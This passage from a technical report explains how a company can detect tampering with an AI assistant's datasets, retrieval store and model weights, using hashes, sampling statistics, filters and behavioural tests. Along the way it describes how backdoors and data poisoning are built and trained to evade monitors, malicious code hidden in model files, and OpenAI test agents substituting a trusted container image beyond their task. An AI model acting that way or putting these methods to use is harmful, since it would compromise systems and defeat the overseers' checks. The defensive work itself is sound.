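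Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that authenticates a signed manifest, recomputes the hashes, and rejects any missing, additional or modified file before the model loads. The program accepted the original model, rejected the altered one, and flagged exactly the six changed tensors. A hash of the whole file would have shown only that something in it had changed. Identifying the changed tensors requires a hash for each one, and a separate tensor-by-tensor comparison confirmed that no others had changed.

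This test demonstrates the procedure but does not measure a detection rate. The result was expected, since any change to a file changes its hash. The test does show that the procedure works on a full-size model and that it matters which parts are hashed. The attack would have gone undetected if the company had hashed only the main body of the model or only the memory table.

Fogel and colleagues state that their program would miss a model that was already malicious when someone signed it, a compromise of the signing or build systems, and a change made while the model is running. These limits apply to any check based on hashes.

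### From a matching hash to a safe artefact

It is tempting to go straight from "the hash matches" to "the artefact is safe". Written out, the inference needs six premises:

1. The checking program hashed the real files and reported the results correctly.
2. The manifest is the current one, and an authorised person signed it.
3. Two different files do not share a hash.
4. The approved files were safe.
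5. The manifest covers everything that shapes the assistant's behaviour.
6. The assistant is running what is in the files.

The first three show that the stored files are identical to the approved ones. This is a strong result, but it is all the comparison can prove. Concluding that the assistant is safe also requires the other three, and hashing cannot show that the approved files were safe. The result also applies only to the moment of the check, since a file that someone altered and then restored between checks will match (see "Whether once a month is often enough").

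The fourth premise fails if the baseline was already bad when it was approved, for example because its data had been poisoned (see "Checking datasets" and "Checking models"). If the example company had downloaded the backdoored Qwen model and hashed it on arrival, every later check would have matched. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that a poisoned dataset in the correct format would pass through their platform and receive a valid signature. The control would then protect the attacker's work, because an engineer who removed the poison would set off an alert.

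Someone who steals the signing key can alter a file, write a new manifest and give it a valid signature. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend replacing keys regularly and keeping them in special hardware that signs on request without releasing the key. Their prototype signs everything with one key pair, so a single theft would cast doubt on every record. An attacker who has taken over the build system may not need to steal the key, because the system will sign the altered files.

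Comparing a file with the hash that the company recorded at approval is a partial defence against stolen signing keys. If a thief steals a supplier's key and re-signs an altered copy of a model that the company already uses, the signature will verify but the hash will not match. This defence fails if the thief gets in before the company first downloads the model. If the stolen key is the company's own, the defence also fails if the thief can edit the record of approved hashes, which is a good reason to keep that record in a log whose latest hash is held by somebody outside the team.

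Loading a model copies its weights from disk into memory, and the assistant then uses that copy. Someone with enough access could change the weights in memory while the file on disk still matches the approved version. Fogel and colleagues note that some systems keep the memory table of a model like Qwen's in the server's main memory, where an attacker might alter it, though they did not try this. Someone could also replace a file in the short time between the check and loading. Checking files immediately before loading shortens that time but doesn't detect later changes in memory. Restarting the assistant from verified files would remove such changes, though the attacker could make them again.

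Finally, an attacker who controls the computer that runs the check can make the program report a match regardless of what it finds, or give it a clean copy of the file to check. Spoczynski and Melara want to solve this with processors that prove which software is running on them, so that outsiders can trust the result. According to their summary, the framework offers faster hashing now, but tamper-proof verification will require future hardware.

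Until then, the example company can run the check from a separate machine, administered by people who do not maintain the assistant. It can also occasionally make a harmless, unannounced change to an artefact to see whether the check reports it. This test would reveal a check that has stopped running or that always reports a match, but probably not an attacker who falsifies the result for one particular file.

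## Checking datasets

Suppose 250 of the example company's 1,000,000 fine-tuning records are poisoned. Comparing the dataset with the approved baseline takes little effort and finds all 250 if somebody added them after approval, but none if they were already there. Finding poisoned records that were present at approval takes a lot of effort, and the available methods often fail.

### Changes made after approval

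OWASP recommends storing hashes of the individual data elements in a safe place and rechecking them regularly. In the example company, each record would have a permanent identifier and its own hash, so software could classify each record every month as unchanged, altered, added or deleted.

Checking the total number of records isn't enough to detect manipulation, because someone who adds 250 records to a dataset of 1,000,000 and deletes 250 others leaves the total unchanged. Deletions matter as much as additions. Someone can change what the next model will learn just by removing the 400 records in which the assistant declines to discuss salaries.

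Routine processing complicates the comparison. A script that strips stray spaces may alter the hash of nearly every record, so a poisoned record could go unnoticed among a million legitimate differences. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every filter and transformation that engineers apply to the data, and the NSA advises saving each lasting update as a new entry and documenting the changes. If the company keeps the approved originals and the log, the monitor can rerun the script on the originals and compare the result with the current dataset. This reveals any record that the script didn't produce, provided the script gives the same output each time.

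Some datasets are lists of links. LAION-400M, a public collection used to train image models, stores the web addresses of images instead of the images. Whoever controls an address can replace the image behind it without changing the list. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would cost about $60. The company therefore has to hash the content it downloads as well as the list of addresses.

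Access logs help detect changes that somebody reverses between checks. If an insider alters the records an hour before a training run and restores them the same evening, the log will still show both edits. Having the training software record a hash of the data it actually reads also helps, since that version shapes the weights.

### How little poison is enough

The monitor needs some idea of how much poison to look for when the poison predates approval. To find out, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They studied pretraining, the first and longest round of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, mostly from the public web. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words)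 per parameter, a standard ratio that gave the largest models 260 billion tokens. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or double the standard amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated each combination three times.

To teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase ended above 200 in models of every size, while the attack failed with 100.

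The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this gave them no protection.

The same paper includes fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to the example company's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean records from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

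These results are evidence against OWASP's suggestion to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. Further training on clean data after the poisoned data may help somewhat. In a separate experiment, this gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

### Replications and limits

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, writing gibberish. Souly and colleagues say they tested a narrow range of backdoors and did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that writing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than frontier models.

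Later work on fine-tuning mostly confirms that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, but the number needed varies a good deal. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor that trains a model to answer "Sure" when a prompt contains a trigger. The threshold was about 50 poisoned records, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 records and whether the model had one billion or eight billion parameters. Above that threshold, the open models complied with around 80% of the triggered requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo said "Sure" and stopped. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a four-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

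Larger models don't seem to be safer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to an otherwise fixed model. Fewer poisoned examples were needed to backdoor a model with 7 billion parameters than one with 1.5 billion, although this is based on three runs at each of the lower poison counts and one at each of the higher counts.

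Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's web address. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", their largest model, with four billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary tasks.

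However, that 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters. The share of prompts that set off the command fell from 20% with the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, which they tested in only one training run. That was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, and the effect was much weaker, so harder behaviours probably take more poisoned documents. A 1.4% success rate might still be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the agent.

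The fine-tuning studies suggest that the example company look for between about fifty and a thousand bad records. This range is also an extrapolation, because the company's dataset of a million records is larger than any of the fine-tuning datasets in these experiments.

### Reading a random sample

The obvious check is to read some of the data. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 records chosen at random from a dataset of 1,000,000. Each poisoned record has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample. If 250 records are poisoned, the chance that the reviewer sees none of them is about 0.999^250, or 78%.

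| Poisoned records in 1,000,000 | Chance that a sample of 1,000 misses all of them | Records to read for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | about 58,000 |
| 250 | 78% | about 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |

At half a minute per record, one person would need 100 hours to read 12,000 records. The company could instead read a different 1,000 each month, which would also give it about a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned record within a year, but by then it may have trained a model on the data. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned record she reads. If she recognises only half of them, the chance that she finds none in a sample of 1,000 rises from 78% to 88%.

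Row comparison makes human review far more productive. Suppose it identifies 20,000 records that arrived this month through the approved route, and all 250 poisoned records are among them. A random sample of 1,000 of these records would contain about twelve poisoned ones, and the chance of drawing none is less than one in 100,000. The reviewer should therefore spend most of her time on new records, before anyone adds them to the baseline.

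### Distributions and duplicates

Software can look for patterns across the whole dataset. The simplest check is to count the records with each label, such as a topic or department, and from each source, then compare the counts with last month's. Counts for smaller groups are more useful than totals. Adding 250 records to a dataset of a million increases the total by only 0.025%, but if 2,000 of the existing records concern supplier payments and the new ones do too, that group grows by 12.5%, and someone should investigate the increase.

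Another check groups nearly identical records. An attacker who copies one poisoned record many times with small changes produces a tight cluster, but a more careful attacker varies the text. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents across 10,000 topics and 50 styles, from forum answers to technical manuals, and they think these documents leave little for such filters to detect. Even so, every document contained a command with the same web address. That might go unnoticed in a web crawl, but an unfamiliar address in 250 unrelated company records would be odd, and a search for newly common strings could find it.

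More elaborate methods convert each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for outliers or separate groups. OWASP suggests having the software remove records above one threshold and alert a person to records above a lower one. It warns that these methods can throw out rare but valid records, and that a skilled attacker can make poisoned records resemble the rest of the data.

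OWASP recommends running such checks on existing records as well as new ones. The same program will give the same result on the same data, so repeating the scan of existing records every month is useful only if something has changed. The company should rescan them when it gets a better detector or somebody publishes a new trigger.

### How accurate a filter has to be

A filter that reads every record avoids the sampling problem, but it has to be very accurate. Banerjee and Aarne work through the figures for a frontier developer:

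1. About 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,000 tokens of poison, must reach the model.
2. A filter that catches 99.9% of the poison lets through one part in a thousand, so the attacker has to supply 287 million tokens.
3. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, reads 100 trillion tokens.
4. The attacker therefore needs to control 0.00029% of the training text. If the filter catches 99%, the share falls to 0.000029%.

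The main assumption behind the result is that 250 documents would still be enough for a model about 385 times larger than the largest that Souly and colleagues tested, which nobody has shown. The result also assumes that the gibberish backdoor is typical, although harder behaviours seem to need more documents. The document length differs slightly from the average of 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues give, which would raise the share in the fourth step to 0.00042%.

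The calculation also assumes the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. An attacker who knows what the filter misses could write only documents of that kind and might need barely more than 250. Partly for this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the workings of their filters secret, even from most of their own staff.

Finally, it assumes that the filter never rejects good data. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that a real one would. If it rejected 1% of clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

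I think the filter is in one respect more useful than the tiny percentages suggest, because the attacker in the first calculation has to get 250,000 documents into the training text instead of 250.

 That is a thousand times the work, and a flood of documents is easier to notice than a trickle.

The example company fares better under the same arithmetic. To get 250 poisoned records past a filter that catches 99%, an attacker would have to submit 25,000, or 2.5% of the dataset, and the monthly counts of added rows and sources should reveal a surge of that size. False alarms are the larger burden. If an attacker submits 250 poisoned records and the filter wrongly flags 1% of good ones, it will flag about 10,000 good records and 248 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged record in forty will be bad.

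### Testing the filter with planted samples

A filter can also stop working without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks in which someone replaces a filter with a less accurate one or corrupts its training data. They recommend canary testing, which means planting known malicious samples and checking that the filter catches them.

In the example company, someone outside the data team could put 50 such records into each month's incoming batch and keep a private list of their hashes. After the filter has run, she checks which ones it caught, removes any that got through, and confirms from the hashes that none remain. She has to do this before training, or the test records will poison the model.

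Fifty planted samples are enough to reveal a filter that somebody has switched off or badly damaged, but too few to show that a filter has the required accuracy. A filter that catches only 94% of poisoned records would still catch all 50 about one time in twenty. To show with similar confidence that it catches at least 99.9%, the company would need to plant about 3,000 samples and see it catch every one. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of poison that the tester planted.

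### Poison that filters do not recognise

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data whose individual records look harmless. They gave Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google, a system prompt telling it to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to a standard set of everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", and every answer that a second model rated as even slightly favourable to the target. One surviving record defines an API as "A software intermediary."

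Other models trained on the surviving records still acquired the preference. Draganov and colleagues measured the preference with 50 questions asking the model to name its favourite thing of some kind. After training on the pro-UK data, with a random tenth removed as a control, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 50% of its answers, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

They then tried two filters to remove the poisoned records. One looked for unusually frequent words. The other used a language model as a judge, which in its strongest version received a full description of the attack and its target. Neither filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned records, and both flagged clean records at comparable rates. Filtering with the fully informed judge did not help, and GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom 56% of the time afterwards.

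Having another model rewrite every answer was more effective. It reduced the figure only to 44% for GPT-4.1 and the United Kingdom, but from 78% to 24% for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini and a dataset favouring Ronald Reagan. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the Reagan result. None of the eleven defences they tried stopped the attack consistently. A classifier trained on real examples of the poisoned data eliminated the preference for Stalin but failed against the other three targets.

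The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned records, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and a version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned records out of 50,000. For the example company, this means that a few hundred such records among a million would probably do little. The records looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

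The danger is greatest when one supplier or one model writes a large part of a dataset. If the example company had a language model draft half a million approved answers, one hostile sentence in that model's metaprompt could affect them all. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic record, because an earlier form of the attack worked only when the model that wrote the data and the model that learned from it had the same origin. Phantom Transfer works between unrelated models, so the company should also record the metaprompt and keep a baseline for it.

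A model can also acquire an inductive backdoor, in which it learns both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from training data that contains neither. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this, according to a summary by Banerjee and Aarne, who knew of no technique for detecting such backdoors. However, Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on two datasets from that work, one of facts about Hitler, which lead a model to adopt his persona, and one about Israeli dishes. The fully informed judge caught every poisoned record in both, with almost no false alarms. The word-frequency filter caught every poisoned record in the Hitler dataset but none in the dishes dataset.

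These results are less contradictory than they look. The judge succeeded because someone had described the attack to it, and a monitor can't describe an attack they don't know exists. But once a company learns of a specific attack, searching its old data for it may well work, which is another reason to keep every dataset that went into a model.

### Feedback and evaluation data

When the company examines a batch of feedback before training, it is useful to count how many votes came from each account and how many accounts approved the same unusual claim, as well as counting records. Hillel and colleagues simulated an attack that poisoned 200 of 2,000 feedback examples. If one user had submitted them all with the same coin-flip wording, both the count by account and a search for near-duplicates would have revealed them. An attacker who used many accounts and varied the wording would be much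 harder to spot.

Evaluation data consists of the questions and expected answers the company uses to test its assistant. Tampering with it can hide a change made elsewhere, although it doesn't change the assistant itself. For example, someone who has weakened the rule on salaries could keep the scores high by deleting the test questions about salaries. Hashing works very well for evaluation sets because they are small and rarely change. Any difference without a change record warrants immediate investigation.

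The monitor should also check whether the training data contains test questions, since a model trained on the answers will score better than it should. The monitor should check who can read the test set, too, because someone with access can choose a trigger that isn't in it.

### Retrieval stores

An attacker needs even fewer documents to poison a retrieval store. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each question it targeted. If the example company's store held 200,000 documents, a random review of 1,000 would miss all five about 97.5% of the time.

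Row comparison still works if software logs every approved edit. The monthly check then looks for document changes that are missing from the log. It should also cover the search index, the separate file that the software uses to find matching documents. Someone who alters the index can stop the assistant from finding the genuine payment policy without changing the policy. Rebuilding the index from the approved documents and comparing search results would reveal this.

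A poisoned document that came in through the approved route has an effect only if the search returns it. The monitor can therefore keep a list of perhaps 200 questions where a false answer would do serious harm, such as which account to pay or where to reset a password. Each month, software runs the searches and reports any document that has newly appeared among the top results. A person can read those documents in an afternoon. This check misses documents that target questions not on the list. A false document added the day after the check could also mislead staff for weeks, so the same searches are worth running whenever a new document enters the store.

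## Checking models

Approved weights stay fixed between fine-tuning runs, so a reviewer can easily compare the example company's model with a baseline. Without one, it is very hard to tell whether the model has been manipulated, because a reviewer can't read weights the way she could read a suspicious document.

### How somebody can change a model

The crudest method is a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the approved weights with others, either by overwriting the file or by changing the setting that determines which file the server loads. Unauthorised fine-tuning is slower. The attacker trains the approved model further on their own examples and saves the result under the old name.

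An attacker can also adjust only a small part of the weights. Fogel and colleagues, who backdoored the Qwen model described earlier, cite attacks that altered only the numbers representing a single trigger word. They first tried their method on a toy model with 14.2 million parameters, which had to choose one of five tools. When they could change both the model's lookup table and the weights that feed the table's values into the calculation, the backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger. When they left the whole table unchanged, it still worked on 90.3%. An attacker therefore doesn't need write access to every part of a model, which matters when a developer distributes the parts as separate files.

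Some model files contain code as well as numbers. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes how a researcher altered a model on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. The researcher controlled an account that held uploaded models, and he added a layer to one of them that could run arbitrary code. He used the layer to start Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and uploaded the altered model again. Anyone who loaded the model would have run Sliver, even without sending the model a prompt.

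Finally, somebody can change the weights in memory, which leaves every file as it was.

| Manipulation | Check that exposes it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model swap | Hash of the file that the server actually loads | The monitor hashes a different copy |
| Unauthorised fine-tuning | Hash of the weights; list of training jobs matched to change records | Somebody approved the new weights without asking how they were made |
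| Direct weight edit | Hash of each block of weights | The edit came before approval |
| Malicious code in a model file | Hash of the file after approval; a code scan and an isolated first load before it | The scanner doesn't recognise the code, or the code waits |
| Change in memory | Hash of the weights in memory; outputs compared with those of a clean copy | The attacker reverses the change, or it affects only inputs with a trigger |

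The company can avoid most of the risk from malicious code by accepting only file formats that hold numbers and their labels, but a model in such a format can still have a backdoor in its numbers.

### Checking the model that is being served

A matching hash on a storage server says little about the model that answered a question this morning. To connect the two, the company needs a record at each step between the file and the answer:

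1. At startup, the loading program hashes every model file and stops if one doesn't match the signed manifest.
2. It writes the hashes, the time and the server's identity to a tamper-evident log.
3. Each month, the monitor lists every server that is answering staff and finds its startup entry in the log.
4. A separate machine loads the approved files and answers a fixed set of prompts, and the monitor compares its outputs with those of the live servers.

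The third step is easy to skip. But if four servers share the work and somebody has swapped the model on one of them, checking the other three won't reveal the swap.

Servers should also request a model by its hash, because a name can come to point at something else. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that got its software through Artifactory, a program that fetches packages and keeps local copies. While trying to take control of a machine it had been set to attack, one agent found a flaw that made Artifactory interpret a request one way when choosing what to fetch and another way when choosing where to save it. Artifactory then fetched a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) from a repository the agents controlled and saved it under the name of a trusted image.

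Any machine that later requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine ran the substituted image. The agents replaced a container image, not a model, but a server that fetches its weights by name from a similar store has the same weakness. If the server also checks the weights against the expected hash, it can reject a substitute.

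Microsoft recommends testing its deployment rule by trying to deploy an approved model and an unapproved one. The example company could similarly test its loading program by trying to load the approved weights and a harmless copy with one number changed.

Hashing weights in memory is harder than hashing a file. Serving software often stores weights at lower precision, rearranges them for speed or divides them among several processors, so the bytes in memory don't match the bytes on disk even when nobody has tampered with them. The company can load the verified files on a clean machine with the same hardware and settings, then use the hash of the loaded weights as the baseline. The hash has to cover every place that holds weights, including main memory, where a server may keep a lookup table like Qwen's, which has about 51 billion parameters.

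Comparing outputs is easier and covers more of the system. The monitor can give the clean copy and the live server the same prompt and record the probability each assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities may differ slightly because processors round numbers differently, so the company first has to measure the normal variation by comparing the approved model with itself several times. If the probabilities usually agree to within 0.001 but the live server's differ by 0.05 on ordinary prompts, the server is probably running different weights or settings. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, since a backdoor may have no noticeable effect on any of the chosen prompts.

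### Weights that are still in training

Each training step typically changes nearly all of a model's weights, so hashes taken a minute apart won't match, and the mismatch doesn't show whether the change was legitimate. There is no approved version to compare with because training hasn't finished. A second run can't supply one either, because rounding and the order of parallel calculations vary between runs.

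Engineers can hash each checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during the run. The training program should log the hash as soon as it saves the file. When training resumes after a pause, the program checks that the checkpoint it loads matches the last logged hash. This catches somebody who edits the saved weights during the pause, but not somebody who changes the training program itself, because the changed program will save bad weights and log a hash that matches them.

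Reviewers can partly check a model by rerunning a few stretches of its training. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and the engineers save a checkpoint every 500, giving 20 stretches. A reviewer picks one at random, starts from the checkpoint at its beginning, uses the logged data and settings, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. This takes about 5% of the original computation, and if only one stretch was altered, the reviewer has a 5% chance of picking it. Rerunning four stretches raises both figures to 20%. The comparison has to allow for rounding, and an attacker could try to keep the change within that allowance.

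Once training ends and the company approves the model, the weights stop changing, so an ordinary hash can again detect unexpected changes. The company can make checking easier by fine-tuning with an adapter instead of altering the downloaded model. The downloaded weights then keep their original hash, and only the adapter needs a new baseline after each training run.

### How many prompts a behavioural check needs

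A behavioural check is useful when hashes can't show whether a model has been manipulated, for example after an approved fine-tuning run or when the monitor suspects a change in memory. The simplest check is to run each version on the same prompts and count the failures, which have to be clearly defined in advance. For the example assistant, a failure might be any answer that reveals part of a colleague's salary.

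Suppose the approved version fails on 2% of such prompts, and the company wants to know whether the rate has risen to 5%. With 100 prompts, it would expect about five failures instead of about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of prompts needed depends on how often the company will tolerate false alarms and missed increases. A two-sided significance level of 5% means that if the rate hasn't changed, the test will report a difference, in either direction, one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that if the rate has risen to 5%, the test will detect the change four times in five.

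The usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With p₁ = 0.02, p₂ = 0.05 and p̄ = 0.035, the two terms in the bracket are about 0.509 and 0.218. Their sum squared is 0.529, and dividing by 0.03² gives 588, or about 590 prompts for each version.

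| True change in the failure rate | Prompts needed per version | Chance that 590 prompts detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 | 20% |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,100 | 52% |
| 2% to 5% | about 590 | 80% |
| 2% to 10% | about 140 | over 99% |

The cost of testing rises steeply as the change in failure rate gets smaller, so an attacker who needs only a slight increase in failures can hide it from any test the company is likely to pay for. The company can save money by testing the approved version only once, since that version doesn't change. If it uses many thousands of prompts for that test, it will know the approved version's failure rate almost exactly, and will then need fewer than 300 prompts a month on the current version to tell a 2% failure rate from a 5% one.

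Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Reducing that chance to 5% means running each test at about the 0.4% level, which raises the number of prompts per version from 590 to about 1,030. It may take fewer prompts to keep the 5% level and repeat any positive test with new prompts before asking anyone to investigate.

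The tests that accompany published attacks are often too small to show that a backdoored model is as good as the original. For example, the backdoored model described earlier answered 84 of 100 questions correctly, while the unmodified Qwen model answered 87. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more often than not. To confirm a real difference of three percentage points, the monitor would need to test each model on about 2,200 questions, if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples.

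### Why a backdoor can pass

The arithmetic above applies to failures spread over ordinary prompts. If a backdoor instead fires on one prompt in a thousand, there is about a 55% chance (0.999^590) that 590 prompts never trigger it. The company would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and someone would still have to notice what could be a single strange answer among 3,000.

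One in a thousand is a realistic rate for a backdoor firing by accident. In the toy model that Fogel and colleagues trained, the backdoor fired on 0.1% of inputs that lacked the trigger. But accidental firing is a flaw, and a backdoor without it never fires on ordinary prompts, however many the company runs.

Attackers can also train a backdoored model to evade the check. Fogel and colleagues trained their toy model to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and the right answer when it is absent, while keeping its output probabilities close to the original model's on inputs without the trigger. They also penalised large changes to the weights. A monitor comparing a live server with a clean copy measures almost exactly this difference in output probabilities, so a backdoor built this way is designed to produce a small reading.

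Banerjee and Aarne describe a further precaution, a backdoor that needs two triggers at once. Their example is a coding agent that writes insecure code only when signs of American software appear together with a particular company's name. A developer who tests it on American software without that name sees nothing wrong.

Behavioural checks work better when the tester knows something about the likely attack. The example company could test all its suppliers' names, the phrases at the top of its standard forms and any published triggers. It should also keep part of the prompt set secret and replace some of it each month.

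### Models behind a supplier's interface

A company that rents a hosted model has no weights to hash, but it can send prompts and compare the answers with those it received when it approved the service. It can also compare failure rates, although an unannounced replacement may perform just as well and leave the failure rate unchanged.

A better test looks for any difference in how the model answers. It could work like this:

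1. At approval, send 20 short prompts 50 times each and save all 1,000 answers.
2. A month later, send the same prompts with the same settings, again 50 times each.
3. For each prompt, work out how often every answer occurred in each month, and add the differences into a single distance.
4. Within each prompt, pool the answers from both months, divide them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
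5. Count how many random divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one. If only 12 do, a distance this large would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time.

This procedure, called a permutation test, doesn't require knowing how the model works. The best prompts are those that produce varied answers, such as a request to name a colour. If the approved version answers "blue" 70% of the time and its replacement does so 50% of the time, about 93 answers from each are enough to detect the change at the same significance and power as before, compared with 590 for the salary test. A change in the proportions is a sign that something behind the interface is different, even though the company doesn't care which colour the model names. Some suppliers also return the probabilities of the next token, so the monitor doesn't have to estimate them from repeated answers.

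The company sets the false alarm rate by choosing the threshold, provided that answers from an unchanged service vary at random. That may not hold if the supplier uses different hardware at busy times, so it is wise to run the test on two ordinary days soon after approval to see how large a distance arises with no known change. The miss rate depends on what the supplier has changed. A different model should be much easier to detect than the same model stored at slightly lower precision, and the test will miss a new version that differs on only one topic unless some prompts concern that topic.

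A positive result may have a cause other than changed weights. The supplier may have edited its own metaprompt, adjusted a filter or altered how the software picks among likely tokens. Whatever the cause, the company should ask the supplier what changed and repeat its security tests in the meantime. A version number in the supplier's replies is convenient, but relies on the supplier to report it accurately.

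A dishonest supplier could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. Sending the prompts through the usual account, at irregular times and mixed with staff questions, makes them harder to recognise.

### Scanning weights for backdoors

A scanner searches a model for a backdoor without being given the trigger or a clean copy for comparison. Banerjee and Aarne divide model auditing into black-box evaluation, which looks for suspicious outputs, and white-box analysis, which looks for malicious patterns in the weights. They consider both significantly underdeveloped.

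In its benchmark, Microsoft tells customers to scan models for embedded backdoors with static analysis tools, which examine a program without running it, and to test models with hostile inputs before approval. Static analysis is suited to finding malicious code in a model file, where an instruction to open a network connection has no innocent purpose. It is much less clear what these tools should look for in a model's billions of learned numbers, or weights, because a weight that belongs to a backdoor looks like any other.

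Tracing a known backdoor is easier. Fogel and colleagues restored the clean values in the lookups that the trigger caused in their toy model, and separately disconnected the lookup table from the rest of the calculation. Either change cut the attack's success rate from 96.6% to at most 0.32%, which established where the backdoor was. They had both the trigger and a clean copy of the values. An investigator with a clean copy could use this method to confirm a suspicion, but a company that has just downloaded an unfamiliar model has neither the trigger nor a clean copy.

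Attackers can also hide backdoors in several places, and a scanner built for one may not check the others. Fogel and colleagues cite backdoors in a model's ordinary weights, in separately loaded adapters, and in the program that defines the order of the model's calculations. A backdoor in that program can survive resetting all the weights and retraining the model.

Before relying on a scanner, the company should ask which models and which kinds of backdoor its makers tested it on, how many backdoored models it caught, and how many clean ones it wrongly flagged. Results from small trials are imprecise. If a scanner catches all 20 backdoored models in a trial and flags none of 12 clean ones, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86% and its true false alarm rate as high as 22%, each at 95% confidence. Both figures assume that the trial models resemble the ones the company will scan,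 which may not hold because researchers usually plant the trial backdoors themselves.

False alarms matter a great deal because backdoored models are presumably rare. If a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, then in a collection of 1,000 models, five of them backdoored, it would flag four or five backdoored models and about 50 clean ones. A flagged model would have about a one in twelve chance of being backdoored, up from one in 200 before the scan. That is enough to justify closer testing, but hardly an accusation against the supplier.

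### Backdoors that testing cannot find

According to a theoretical argument from cryptography, some backdoors will escape any amount of testing. The argument uses the same kind of digital signatures that protect a manifest.

Suppose an attacker has a model and a pair of digital signature keys. He adds a small calculation to the model that splits each input into two parts and checks whether the second part is a valid signature for the first. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. The attacker can set off the backdoor on any request by signing it.

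Even a tester who can put unlimited questions to both the original and the altered model will find a difference only if she produces an input that contains a valid signature. Without the private key, she would have to forge one, which cryptographers believe no practical computer can do if the signature scheme is good. This trigger is harder to find than an ordinary trigger phrase, which somebody might guess or stumble on, because it is different for every request and as hard to guess as a key.

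The argument applies only to a tester who sees nothing but inputs and outputs. Somebody who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, because it would look quite unlike anything that training normally produces. Proving that it can be hidden from that person too would require showing that the altered weights are indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. The argument also concerns what is possible, and the attacks discussed so far are much simpler. If a rare phrase is enough as a trigger, an attacker has little reason to build a signature check into a language model.

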